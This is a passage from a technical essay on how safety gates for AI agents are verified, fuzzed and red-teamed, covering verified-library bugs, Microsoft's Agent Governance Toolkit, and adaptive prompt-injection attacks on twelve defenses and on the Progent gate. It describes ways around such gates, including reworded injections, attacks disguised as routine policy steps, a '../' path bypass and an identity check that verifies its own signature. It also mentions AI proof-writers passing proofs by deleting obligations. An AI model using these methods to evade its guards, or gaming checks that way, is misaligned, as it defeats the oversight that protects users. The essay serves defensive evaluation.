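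Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked at three research prototypes that keep data consistent across several servers: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs:

- 11 in the shim layer, the code that connects the verified program to the network, the disk and its clients;
- 2 in specifications;
- 3 in the tools that run the verification.

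The researchers found no bugs in the verified systems' protocols, although they spent more than eight months searching specifically for them. Mature unverified systems had many such bugs.

Several of the shim bugs came from wrong assumptions about the network. Verdi's server was written as if one call to the operating system would return a client's whole request. Requests can arrive in pieces, and a partial one crashed the server. Chapar's algorithms were designed for a reliable network, but its servers used UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets, so a duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one. Another Verdi bug let a client insert a second command by putting a line break in the name of a record, after which the server gave wrong answers to later requests.

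An agent's gate also has a shim layer, the code that turns the model's output into a tool call, hands it to the policy engine and passes on the approved version. Moon and Varshney's PocketFlow proof assumes that part of this code is correct.

Fonseca and colleagues also found that the faulty interface parts typically ran to only a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of everything the proofs assumed. They built a toolkit, PK, that tests mainly those parts and detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Three prototypes are a small sample, but testing a few hundred more lines is little extra work for a developer who has already completed a proof.

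### The libcrux dispute

libcrux is a partly verified cryptographic library in Rust from the company Cryspen. Its developers use a tool called hax to translate Rust into F*, a proof language, and prove properties of the translation. Much of the dispute concerns two algorithms designed to resist quantum computers: ML-KEM, with which two parties agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which signs messages. (In June 2026 Cryspen moved this work to a spin-off, as Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026) explains, so some later texts use that name.)

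In November 2025, Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux generated different keys from the same starting value on different machines. Some ARM processors lack an instruction that speeds up SHA-3, a hash function, so libcrux had substitute code for those processors. According to GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025), that unverified code passed the wrong arguments, which led to incorrect shared secrets and invalid signatures.

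On February 5, 2026, Nadim Kobeissi's firm Symbolic Software published four more flaws in Cryspen's libraries. The worst was in hpke-rs, a library for encrypting messages to a public key. Each message encrypted under the same key needs a unique number, called a nonce. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) reports that hpke-rs counted messages with a 32-bit number, so after about 4.3 billion messages the counter silently returned to zero and the nonces repeated. This is the same arithmetic mistake as in the Lean runtime, and here it lets an attacker recover plaintext or forge messages, depending on the cipher.

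Cryspen's chief scientist, Bhargavan (2026), gave the company's side on February 12 in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He wrote that across a decade of projects, bugs had repeatedly appeared in unverified components such as wrappers and platform-specific code, while large verified components stayed free of them. He said that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" of libcrux so far. He also called the library young and advised anyone considering it to talk to its developers first.

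Bhargavan supported this with the record of HACL*, an older verified library that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers generate 135,000 lines of low-level code from 245,000 lines of verified F*. The library also has 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code, which is where users most often found bugs over nine years. Twice, however, the verified code was wrong because it correctly implemented a faulty specification, and the team had to change both the code and the proofs.

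After Bhargavan's statement, Kobeissi responded by reporting three flaws in libcrux's verified part in Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which his firm's index also dates February 12. A fourth followed on February 19.

The F* specification of ML-KEM used the wrong constant to expand compressed numbers. To expand a value y stored in d bits, the standard multiplies it by 3329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can do this by adding 2^(d−1), half the divisor, before it divides and rounds down. The specification instead added 1664, which is the right number for compression. With d = 1 and y = 0, the standard gives 0 and the specification gives 832. Kobeissi says the two disagree on every input at each size ML-KEM uses, which is slightly too strong because both turn 0 into 0 when d = 11.

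ML-KEM multiplies polynomials in a transformed representation, much as audio software may work with frequencies instead of a waveform. At one point in encryption, the specification added a transformed polynomial to ordinary ones without converting it back.

A proof about reading 12-bit numbers included a false lemma, which stated that each result fits into a single bit. The results range from 0 to 4095. Someone had apparently copied the lemma from the 1-bit case.

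Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) describes a function in the ML-DSA specification that should multiply x by y but multiplies x by x. The same file contains roughly five statements about this function that the prover accepts without proof. One of them, that multiplying by zero gives zero, is false under the faulty definition, which makes 5 times 0 equal 25.

The Rust code that users ran was correct in all four places, but Kobeissi found that some of the evidence for its correctness was worthless. A correct program cannot satisfy a wrong specification, so a full check of ML-KEM would have failed and exposed the wrong constant and the missing step. No full check took place because the build system accepted the relevant modules without proof.

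The false lemma survived in a similar way. By default, the build accepted certain slow proofs without checking them, and Kobeissi found nothing in the repository that turned the full check on. Yet Cryspen's status page listed the module as verified for correctness. Bhargavan had written that every change to the repository "must reverify all the code before being merged", but if Kobeissi read the build files correctly, changes could be merged without rechecking the slow proofs.

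The multiplication error may not make all dependent proofs unsound, although he argues that it does. The specification hides the faulty definition from the solver, and the accepted statements describe real multiplication, which is what the processor performs. Proofs that use only those statements could still be right about the hardware. But a proof that uses the definition itself will run into a contradiction, from which a prover can derive anything.

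The June 25, 2026 revision of *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) covers thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, and these four were in verified specification or proof code. Kobeissi uses "verification theatre" to mean a gap between what developers claim to have verified and what they have verified. One of the nine bugs in unverified code caused real decryption failures in Signal's messaging protocol, which supports Bhargavan's view of where bugs cluster.

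Verified software can also contain a lot of unverified code. For ML-DSA, Cryspen had marked 27 modules for verification, mostly arithmetic and encoding, but left out the main logic for signing and for checking signatures. That logic must reject a signature if any number in it is too large, but a programmer had doubled the limit. In one version of ML-DSA, the doubled limit was 262,066, but the format cannot hold a number above 131,072, so the check never rejected anything.

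Outside tests are reassuring about the core of libcrux's ML-KEM code. Symbolic Software (2026) ran 78 tests in March, and libcrux passed 54, skipped 24 and failed none. *cross checking post quantum kem part 2* (2026) reports no disagreements among several ML-KEM libraries, including libcrux, in about 181 million calls. However, the Go standard library and several others also had no failures in Symbolic Software's tests, so unlike the comparison with CompCert, these results don't show that the proofs made the difference.

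#### Advisories and credit

The two sides also argued over disclosure. In Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (March 7, 2026), Kobeissi says that Cryspen closed his four proposed fixes, blocked him from its repositories, called his disclosures irresponsible and then applied the fixes without crediting him. He also objects that Cryspen rated the repeating nonce as "medium severity" and described the repair only as a fix to a counter. Bhargavan doesn't mention the block in his post, but he asks reviewers to be constructive and patient and to report vulnerabilities by email.

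The public records support part of each account. Cryspen's libcrux advisory, as reproduced in a GCVE (2026) record last changed on February 27, names Kobeissi as the first to report two of the flaws, so the complaint about credit was at least partly out of date by March 7. The hpke-rs advisory, in a GCVE (2026) record last changed on March 25, credits him with reporting the counter flaw and a missing check on keys. On severity, Kobeissi's view has more support. RustSec's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026) rates the counter flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10. Cryspen's stated policy, in GitLab's *Bug fixes in hpke-rs, hpke-rs-rust-crypto* (2026), is to issue an advisory for every release that contains bug fixes and to encourage users to upgrade. Users therefore hear about each fix, but the fix for a dangerous flaw can look like routine maintenance.

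Both men have interests to protect. Bhargavan was defending his company's main library. Kobeissi sells audits, and in May his firm released a competitor to hpke-rs.

#### The comparison with AWS

Kobeissi also found the same types of failure in the verified parts of AWS's cryptographic library. He thinks AWS handles these failures better because it runs its proofs automatically whenever the code changes and clearly documents what they cover. For example, mlkem-native, an ML-KEM implementation that AWS uses, comes with a long document on the scope, assumptions and risks of its proofs.

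The word "verified" can cover different properties in different parts of the same library. Slides by Amazon Web Services (2026) list 191 proofs for the C code in mlkem-native and 36 for the assembly code. The C proofs cover memory safety and type safety. Only the assembly proofs also cover functional correctness, meaning that the code computes the right result. Someone who deploys the C version therefore has proof that it will not corrupt memory, but has to rely on testing to check that its results are correct.

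Well-documented software can still contain bugs. Rogers's *Using AISLE to Find Vulnerabilities in Amazon's Crypto Stack* reports vulnerabilities in AWS's cryptographic library and in its software for secure connections. He writes for AISLE, which sells the AI tool that found them.

### Four causes

Four causes account for nearly all of these flaws. Some have two causes, as with the shim bugs that began with a wrong assumption about the network.

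| Cause | Flaws | How to find such flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Code left unproved | lean-zip's archive parser; wrong translations by CompCert; the 11 shim bugs; nine flaws in libcrux and hpke-rs | Ordinary review and testing, concentrated just outside the boundary |
| Wrong specification | The 2 specification bugs in the distributed systems; libcrux's wrong constant, missing step and faulty multiplication; the two HACL* errors | Comparing the specification with the standard and running it on known examples |
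| False assumption about the platform | The overflow in the Lean runtime; Verdi's partial requests; Chapar's lost and duplicated packets | Testing on every real platform, with bad networks and extreme inputs |
| Proof not actually checked | libcrux's false lemma; 2 of the 3 tool bugs in the distributed systems, which could make the verifier accept incorrect programs | Rerunning every proof from scratch and searching for skipped steps |

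The remaining tool bug stopped verification from working at all. That is a nuisance, but it gives nobody false confidence.

A wrong specification does the most harm when the code matches it, because the proofs then succeed despite the error. This happened in HACL*. In libcrux, the code and the specification differed, so a proper check would have caught the error. Agent middleware risks the same failure as HACL* when one language model writes both a rule and the property meant to test it.

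Translating code between languages adds another assumption. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) built five examples of insecure Rust code that passed ordinary tests and that hax translated without a warning, although the proofs would miss the security problem. In some of them, the F* version behaved differently from the Rust. He planted these flaws himself, so they are weak evidence of how often such gaps occur by accident. The examples matter more if a deployer has reason to distrust whoever wrote the code.

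Newer projects have started to show more clearly which code has been verified. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes how the verifiers of SymCrypt, a widely deployed cryptographic library, put a "verify" label on the covered functions in the source code. A reviewer can then see where the proofs stop without consulting a separate status page, which in libcrux's case was wrong. The verification work also uncovered minor flaws in the Rust code.

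Unchecked proofs become a bigger risk when AI writes them, since a model told to make a proof pass may find a way to do so without proving anything. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports that its system, CryptoProver, produced the internal specifications and proofs for full verification of one library in 11.4 hours, at a recorded cost of $466.99. The researchers added eight automatic checks rather than rely on telling the model to be honest. Among other things, the checks look for deleted proof obligations, edits to protected files and old proofs copied from the project's history. But the proofs cover only the library's portable code, not the versions tuned for particular processors. The libcrux failure in November 2025 came from code specific to one kind of processor.

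## What do large test suites and fuzzing show?

Fuzzers found the crashes in lean-zip and many of the bugs in Cedar. Developers who prove nothing about their middleware usually still test it, and release announcements tend to give the number of tests and mention a fuzzer. A deployer can learn little from either fact without knowing what counts as a failure in those tests.

An ordinary test pairs one input with the right answer. For example, a test might check that the gate denies a write to `/workspace/../home/owner/payroll.xlsx`. Developers rerun the whole suite whenever the code changes, so they notice if an old bug comes back, but someone has to think of each case first. Fuzzing generates the inputs automatically, but nobody can write down the right answers for ten million of them.

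### How a fuzzer searches

Purely random input seldom gets far. A policy engine that expects structured text will reject almost any string of random bytes within its first few lines of code. Coverage-guided fuzzers get deeper by recording which parts of the program each input reaches:

1. The developer supplies seeds, which are a few valid inputs, such as a request to write `/workspace/notes.txt`.
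2. The fuzzer picks a stored input and mutates it. It may flip a bit, delete a few characters or splice in part of another input.
3. It runs the program on the result. Counters at each branch of the program record which code ran.
4. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer stores it as a new starting point. Otherwise it discards the input.
5. It goes back to step 2, often thousands of times a second.

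Step 4 makes the search practical. Suppose a parser makes four checks in a row, and a random change has one chance in a thousand of satisfying each. Satisfying all four at once would take about a trillion attempts. If the fuzzer stores each partial success and builds on it, it needs roughly a thousand attempts per check, or four thousand in total.

### What counts as a failure

A fuzzer can detect crashes without a description of what the program should do, because the operating system reports them, but wrong decisions produce no such report. For example, the simplest gate for /workspace checks only how a path begins. If a mutation changes a letter in "workspace", the gate denies the request, and the fuzzer stores the input because it ran the denial code for the first time. If a mutation instead inserts "../" after the folder name, the gate allows the request. The fuzzer discards this working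 attack because nothing crashes and the same code runs as for the seed.

To keep that input, the fuzzer needs a test oracle, which is a way to decide whether a result is right. Cedar's developers used a second implementation as their oracle. A developer of the /workspace gate could instead run each allowed write on a disposable disk and check which file changed. That would expose the ".." attack, and also the symbolic link attack if the fuzzer can create symbolic links.

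An oracle can also compare two runs. For example, adding a rule that forbids something should never turn a denial into a permission. A fuzzer can check this for millions of random policies without needing the right answer for any single request.

All of these require someone to state what the gate must do, just as a proof does. The fuzzer covers fewer inputs than a proof, but it runs the real program, including its parser and runtime.

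### The chance of something new

After a long run without surprises, a developer may want to know how likely the next input is to produce one. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, gives a simple answer:

chance that the next input shows a new behavior ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of inputs run so far, and f₁ is the number of behaviors that exactly one input has triggered. A behavior can be anything the fuzzer can tell apart, such as the set of branches that ran. If a fuzzer has run 10 million inputs and 5 behaviors have occurred exactly once, the estimate is 5 in 10 million, or 1 in 2 million.

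To see why, suppose the ten million inputs were shuffled. The last one would show a new behavior only if it were one of the five whose behavior no other input showed. If pᵢ is the probability that an input shows behavior i, the chance that the next input shows something new is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ over all behaviors. The expected value of f₁/n is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. The terms of the two sums differ only by a factor of (1 − pᵢ), which is close to 1 for rare behaviors, and common behaviors contribute almost nothing to either sum.

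The argument assumes that the next input comes from the same source as the earlier ones. A coverage-guided fuzzer partly violates this assumption, because each input it stores changes what it generates next, so its estimates are approximate. The assumption fails completely for a deliberate attacker. If a gate mishandles one particular eight-byte sequence, a random generator has about a 1 in 18 quintillion chance of producing it on a given attempt, but someone who has read the source code can enter it on the first try.

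A bug also doesn't always produce a new behavior. The simple /workspace gate has only two branches, and a fuzzer soon runs each one millions of times. f₁ and the estimate are then both zero, but the ".." attack still works.

### What Microsoft tests

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is a good case to examine because its developers publish so much about how they test it. It is open-source middleware that checks each tool call against rules written in Cedar or one of two other formats. In its release announcement of April 2, 2026, *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, Microsoft claimed more than 9,500 tests and continuous fuzzing with ClusterFuzzLite, a tool that runs fuzzers automatically. By mid-May, the project's front page, *Agent Governance Toolkit*, listed more than 13,000 tests.

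The announcement counts tests across seven packages, and several of these do work far removed from checking tool calls. One signs plugins, for example, and another applies policies while developers train models. *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, an overview on a documentation site about AI agents, gives a partial breakdown. It counts 992 conformance tests, which compare the software with ten written specifications, and gives figures for six of them:

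| Specification | Conformance tests |
|---|---|
| Audit and compliance | 157 |
| Adapters for agent frameworks | 152 |
| Identity and trust | 135 |
| Gateway for tool servers | 127 |
| Execution limits | 80 |
| Policy engine | 68 |

The policy engine has the fewest tests. This may be reasonable, since a small deterministic engine needs fewer tests than a library of adapters, and other tests in the suite may also cover it. But a deployer who cares mainly about the engine's decisions learns very little from the total of 13,000.

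The front page also lists seven fuzz targets, covering policy, injection, tool servers, sandboxing and trust. A fuzz target is a short program that passes generated input to one part of the code. The list shows where the input goes but not what counts as a failure. This matters because the engine denies an action if an error occurs while it is evaluating a policy. Denying is the safe choice, but a fuzzer that looks only for errors in the evaluator would mostly find requests that the engine denies by accident. It would miss a forbidden call that the engine allows, because that causes no error. Before relying on the fuzzing, a deployer should therefore read the targets to see whether they check the engine's decisions.

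The toolkit also has a command that lets deployers test their own agents. According to Microsoft's *Red-Team Testing Your AI Agents*, it runs five built-in attack scripts with a total of 13 steps, and the default passing score is 70%. Because the tests are fixed, they are useful mainly for catching careless configurations. The command can also scan an agent's standing instructions for defenses against twelve types of attack. When a defense is missing, the tutorial recommends adding a sentence such as "Never break character." Its sample prompt consists largely of such sentences and scores 100 out of 100, but Microsoft's main argument for the toolkit is that models do not reliably follow such instructions.

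### 26.67% against zero

That argument depends on one comparison. According to the front page, safety instructions in a prompt have a 26.67% violation rate in red-team tests, while the toolkit's enforcement has a 0.00% rate.

The first figure comes from an internal test that Microsoft described on April 22 in *Securing MCP*. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools.) Testers used 45 adversarial prompts and 15 valid requests, all based on a list of ten risks for AI agents from OWASP, a nonprofit that catalogs security weaknesses. The only protection was a set of instructions to the model. Microsoft says that more than one in four adversarial scenarios succeeded, which works out to 12 of 45.

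The test's history is less clear. The March edition of Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit* describes a suite of 30 scenarios, and 26.67% matches both 8 of 30 and 16 of 60. Either the rate stayed exactly the same as the suite grew, or someone copied the percentage from one description to the next. The March edition also warns readers not to treat the results as universal guarantees, but the May front page states both percentages without that warning.

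Even the figure of 12 out of 45 is a rough measurement. If the prompts were a random sample of attacks, the true rate could plausibly be between about 16% and 41%. The April post doesn't name the model or give the wording of its instructions, and either could change the result a great deal. The test does support Microsoft's modest conclusion in April that nobody should treat a model's compliance with its instructions as a security boundary.

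The zero is weaker evidence than it looks. If a violation means a call that the written rules forbid, any engine that enforces those rules correctly scores zero, as LeanGuard did, even if the rules don't cover everything an attacker might want. A gate that refused every request would also score zero, so readers need to know how many of the 15 valid requests went through. Microsoft doesn't report that number alongside the comparison.

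The sample is also small. A gate that let through 6% of attacks would still have about a one in sixteen chance of blocking all 45 attacks in a random sample. Testing more prompts would reduce that uncertainty, but only for attacks that resemble the ones in the sample.

### Limits in the documentation

Microsoft is unusually open about the toolkit's limits. Its *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* lists twelve gaps, and several directly affect what a deployer has to believe.

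The toolkit checks each action separately, so it misses the harmful combinations of permitted actions that Kaptein, of the startup Kyvvu, warned about. Microsoft plans rules for sequences of actions but had not released them when it wrote the page.

The toolkit also does not detect prompt injection that reaches the agent indirectly and corrupts its reasoning. Like IronCurtain, the engine can only contain the damage. This limitation is hard to reconcile with the April announcement, which claimed that the toolkit addresses all ten OWASP risks with deterministic enforcement. The announcement said a "semantic intent classifier" handles the first risk, goal hijacking. The limitations page is safer to rely on, since a company has little reason to invent weaknesses in its own product.

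If nobody has loaded a policy, the engine allows everything. Microsoft describes a developer who installs the toolkit, forgets the policy files and sees a dashboard that shows the agent as "governed". Microsoft credits this finding to a red-team analysis by an outside firm, Periculo, and recommends a strict mode that denies anything the rules do not explicitly allow. However, the first Python example on the front page blocks two tools by name and allows all others, so a new tool that can delete files would pass unless someone remembered to block it.

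Another gap is that the toolkit's versions for different programming languages give agents identifiers with different prefixes. A rule that matches one prefix does not apply to agents with the other, so a ban written for Python agents could miss an agent written in Rust.

According to the front page, the engine and the agent run in the same process. Microsoft recommends a separate container for each agent, but the March edition places the middleware inside the container too. The container protects the rest of the machine from the agent but leaves the gate as exposed as Kyvvu's library, which also runs inside the agent's process. Testing the engine's decisions cannot show that the gate is tamper-proof.

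### Reviews from outside

Five days after the release, Gooding (2026) wrote in *Microsoft Releases Open Source Toolkit for AI Agent Runtime Security* that no third-party audits existed and that Microsoft had published no independent validation of the intent classifier against real attacks. Her employer, Socket, sells protection against malicious software packages, but Microsoft could easily have corrected either claim by publishing a report.

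Little suggests that the situation has changed. Rubinlake's technology assessment *Agent Governance Toolkit*, which was online in September 2026 and covers releases up to version 4.1.0, cites outside red-team work but no audit. It also found no documented production deployment, although the project had claimed nine adopters "across production, pilot, and research" on its front page in May. Rubinlake recommends a limited trial on one non-critical agent.

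Rubinlake also reports that a red-team analysis found 15 ways around the toolkit's enforcement, though it called the architecture sound on paper. The number alone is weak evidence because Rubinlake doesn't describe the flaws. They could be variants of one mistake or unrelated mistakes, which would require very different responses.

*Authentication Bypass in Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit at 573f989*, a review on the blog flyingpenguin, is more useful because it explains what is wrong. It examines one version of the code in all five programming languages. The toolkit includes functions that verify an agent's identity, and these have tests and appear in the documentation as a main feature. But the reviewer found no place where the working system calls them. The gate therefore accepts whatever name the caller supplies and uses it to apply rules, limit the rate of requests and write the log.

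In three of the languages, the main check would not have helped even if the system had called it. The check is supposed to make the other agent sign a random number with its secret key. Instead, the local program signs the number with a key it already holds and verifies its own signature, so the check always succeeds.

The review is one blogger's reading of the code and includes no reply from Microsoft. The design is also partly defensible, because a library may reasonably leave authentication to the application that uses it, and an owner with one agent and one policy loses little beyond a reliable log. That defense is harder to accept for a product that advertises "zero-trust identity". It fails altogether if several agents with different permissions share a gate, because an agent with few rights could claim the name of one with many.

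More tests of the same kind would not have revealed the missing calls. A unit test calls the function directly, so it passes even if nothing else in the program calls it. Coverage figures can mislead for the same reason, because they count the function as covered even if only the tests run it. A single test with an impostor, which the function must reject, would have exposed the self-confirming check, but additional tests with honest agents would all have passed.

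The next table applies the same question to the flaws in the review and to two of the gaps that Microsoft admits.

| Flaw | Would more tests of the same sort find it? | A test that would |
|---|---|---|
| The system never calls its identity checks | No | Send a request under a false name to the running gate and require a refusal |
| The identity check confirms its own signature | Only if one includes an impostor | Give the check an impostor and require it to fail |
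| The log's tamper check raises a false alarm once the log has overflowed | Probably, if they fill the log | Fuzz the log with random entries and run the check after each |
| The log disappears when the program restarts | No | Restart the program and look for the old entries |
| The engine allows everything if no policy is loaded | No, because it is the documented default | Start the system without a policy and require a refusal |
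| Two permitted actions together leak data | No | Run whole tasks and check what data leaves the system |

Only the overflowing log is a natural target for fuzzing. Most of the other tests need a complete system with a caller, a gate, a tool and a log, and each requires someone to decide in advance that a particular outcome is unacceptable.

flyingpenguin recommends the first test in the table for any product of this kind: send an unsigned request to the running system and see whether it refuses. The answer can change between versions. Rubinlake lists the verification of signed identity tokens among the features of version 4.0.0, which also merged 45 Python packages into 5. A deployer should therefore run the test on the version they have installed, and again after each upgrade.

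## What do attackers who adapt reveal that fixed tests miss?

A static benchmark measures how well a defense resists attacks written before the test began. AgentDojo, a popular one, runs an agent in simulated services such as a bank, an office chat and a mailbox. Each of its 629 security cases pairs a user's request with an attacker's goal, such as a payment to the wrong account. The benchmark hides the attacker's instructions in something the agent has to read, then checks whether the agent carries them out. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which it does.

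AgentDojo's standard attack uses the same wording every time, and anyone developing a defense can read it, so a filter can score well just by recognizing that wording. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested PIGuard, a classifier trained to detect injections, and it stopped every standard attack on all the models they tried. When they had another language model rewrite the attacks, 28.0% succeeded against an agent running GPT-4o-mini with the filter in place.

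A defense may also score well only because the model already resists the attack. In the same study, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell for the standard attack in only 0.3% of cases without any protection, so a filter that did nothing would have scored very well on that model. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a similar problem. No attack from a selection of existing test cases succeeded in any configuration, protected or not, because the model was recent. On newly generated cases, attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent 17.5% of the time.

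### How retries add up

An attacker who fails can usually try again, by rewording the message or sending it to someone else. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

PromptGuard 2, the classifier in Meta's LlamaFirewall, missed 2.5% of the attacks in Meta's own test set. If each of an attacker's rewordings had that chance of getting past it, the odds that at least one would succeed would be slightly better than even after 28 rewordings and 92% after 100. Even if the chance of hijacking each agent were only 0.2%, an attacker who sent a message to 1,000 agents would have an 86% chance of hijacking at least one.

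Few companies publish the figures needed to check this formula. VentureBeat compared safety documents for models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and only Anthropic's showed how attack success grows with the number of attempts. The next table applies the formula to three of Anthropic's models. The Opus 4.5 measurements are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others are from Anthropic's Opus 5 system card, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

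| Model | Success on 1 attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The security firm Gray Swan ran all of these tests, but the Opus 4.5 figures appear to come from a different benchmark, so they don't show how much the models have improved.

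The formula overestimates the success rate every time, and by a lot at 100 attempts, probably because p differs between scenarios. In an extreme case, every attempt succeeds in 5 of 100 scenarios and no attempt succeeds in the other 95. The success rate is then 5% after either one attempt or a hundred, while the formula predicts 99.4% after a hundred. Real scenarios fall somewhere between this case and full independence.

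The formula can also err in the other direction, because it assumes that p stays constant, and an attacker who learns from each failure raises p. A low rate over the first few attempts is then weak evidence about later attempts.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, shows the newer model doing about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection evaluation in the card. For agents that browse the web, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software succeeded in 129 scenarios. That is a very good result, but if the scenarios were a random sample, a true success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successful attacks about one time in twenty.

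Cheaper models can be less resistant to attack than flagship models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On a separate Gray Swan benchmark, it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly when it operated a graphical interface. These tests evaluated models, not middleware, but a deployer who switches models behind the same middleware can't assume that the old test results still apply.

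### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) is the best-known demonstration of what adaptive attackers can do. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations attacked twelve published defenses, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

They used four kinds of attacker:

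- A gradient-based attacker uses the model's internal numbers to work out which changes to a text would help.
- A reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model that they trained on the results of its own attempts.
- A search attacker keeps a pool of promising texts and has a language model produce variations on them.
- Human attackers competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

All four methods generate a text, measure how well it works, keep what worked and repeat. For each defense, Nasr and colleagues chose the methods they thought most likely to succeed.

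| Approach | Defense | Result of the strongest automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for both, against as little as 1% for fixed attacks |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training the model on known attacks | StruQ, Circuit Breakers | 100% for both |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96%, against a reported 2% for fixed attacks |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for all three |
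| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check that the attacker doesn't know | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case; its developers had reported almost no missed attacks |
| | MELON | 76% without knowledge of the defense, 95% with it |

PromptGuard's result matters most for middleware, because LlamaFirewall relies on PromptGuard. The attacker in this test saw the filter's confidence score after every attempt. That is a considerable advantage over someone attacking a deployed agent from outside, who would normally see only whether the attack worked. But PromptGuard is open source, so an attacker can run a private copy and read the scores there.

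Many of the successful texts did not look like attacks. One presented deleting a file as a routine step under a company's new policy for calendar changes. A filter that checks such a text without access to the user's request can hardly flag it without also flagging a lot of ordinary business mail.

The percentages cannot be used to rank the defenses, because Nasr and colleagues tested different defenses with different benchmarks and attackers. For AgentDojo, they used a subset of 80 cases. RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly address jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model misbehave, so their failure is weak evidence about agents that read a stranger's email. The reinforcement-learning attacker also had five tries in each of 32 sessions per case, so its success rates measure what a persistent attacker eventually achieves and are not comparable with single-attempt rates.

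More than 500 people took part in the human competition, which had 40 challenges. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls while it worked, and together they beat every challenge. Nasr and colleagues compared the search attacker with the humans on a subset of scenarios, and the search attacker succeeded in 69% of them and the humans in 100%. A scenario counted as broken if any person broke it, so the human figure shows what a large crowd with good feedback can do rather than how dangerous a typical attacker is.

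All twelve defenses depend on the behavior of a model, either the agent itself or a detector. None is a policy engine that checks tool calls against fixed rules. The twelve did not include CaMeL, a system of that kind that five of the fourteen researchers had helped design.

### Nine configurations and one filter that held

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) included a deterministic check among the defenses they attacked in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. Most of the team works for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends the company's tools.

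The target was a chatbot running Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. Its standing instructions contained three secrets, such as an access token, which an attacking model tried to extract through ordinary conversation. In each round, the attacking model sent ten messages, kept the five most successful for the next round and wrote new ones. The team ran more than 20,000 attacks against nine configurations, one with no defense.

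After 25 rounds, or 250 attacks, the undefended chatbot had revealed everything, but none of the defenses had completely failed. The researchers then continued until a defense suffered a critical leak or survived 500 rounds.

| Defense | Round of the critical leak |
|---|---|
| Screening of the user's input by fixed patterns and a model | 39 |
| Rules such as "never reveal credentials" | 49 |
| Markers around the user's input | 84 |
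| A stated order of priority between instructions | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the other instructions | 277 |
| Output filter | None in 500 rounds |
| All defenses combined | None in 500 rounds |

Attackers got almost nothing for dozens or hundreds of rounds and then extracted the secrets in a single round. Someone who stopped testing the last of the five broken defenses after 2,700 attacks would have reported that it held, although it broke fewer than ten rounds later.

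The output filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the chatbot's instructions. It checks only the reply, not the incoming message, so no message can override its decision. Further runs of the filter, alone and combined with the other defenses, also produced no leaks. The paper reports a total of 15,000 attacks, but six runs of 5,000 come to 30,000.

However, the researchers' scoring makes the zero less impressive. They counted a leak when a reply contained a secret, the chatbot's name or at least seven consecutive words of its instructions, and the filter blocks replies on nearly the same criteria. If the model revealed a secret in altered form, such as with its characters reordered, the filter could let it through and the scorer would not count it. The result shows that the filter reliably blocks exact copies, but a different test is needed to find out whether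 an attacker can extract the information in another form.

The paper's claim that every defense relying on the model eventually broke is also too strong. One configuration combined all the defenses except the output filter. It leaked 23 times in 5,000 attacks, but the highest score was 0.10 and one complete secret would have scored at least 0.30, so it leaked only fragments. It might have failed later, as others did, but the experiment doesn't show that.

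### Do deterministic gates hold up better?

A gate that checks actions makes an attacker's job harder, because the attacker must both fool the agent and find an action that the rules allow. Narisetty and colleagues argued in June 2026 that this advantage was largely untested, because developers had measured such gates mainly against fixed attacks, the same way they had measured the defenses that later failed.

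Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, an open-source gate that checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a set of rules. The check is deterministic, but a language model writes the rules for each task and can loosen them as the agent works. The researchers attacked that model with an injection that described the harmful action as a harmless step that someone had already authorized, hoping the model would add it to the permitted actions.

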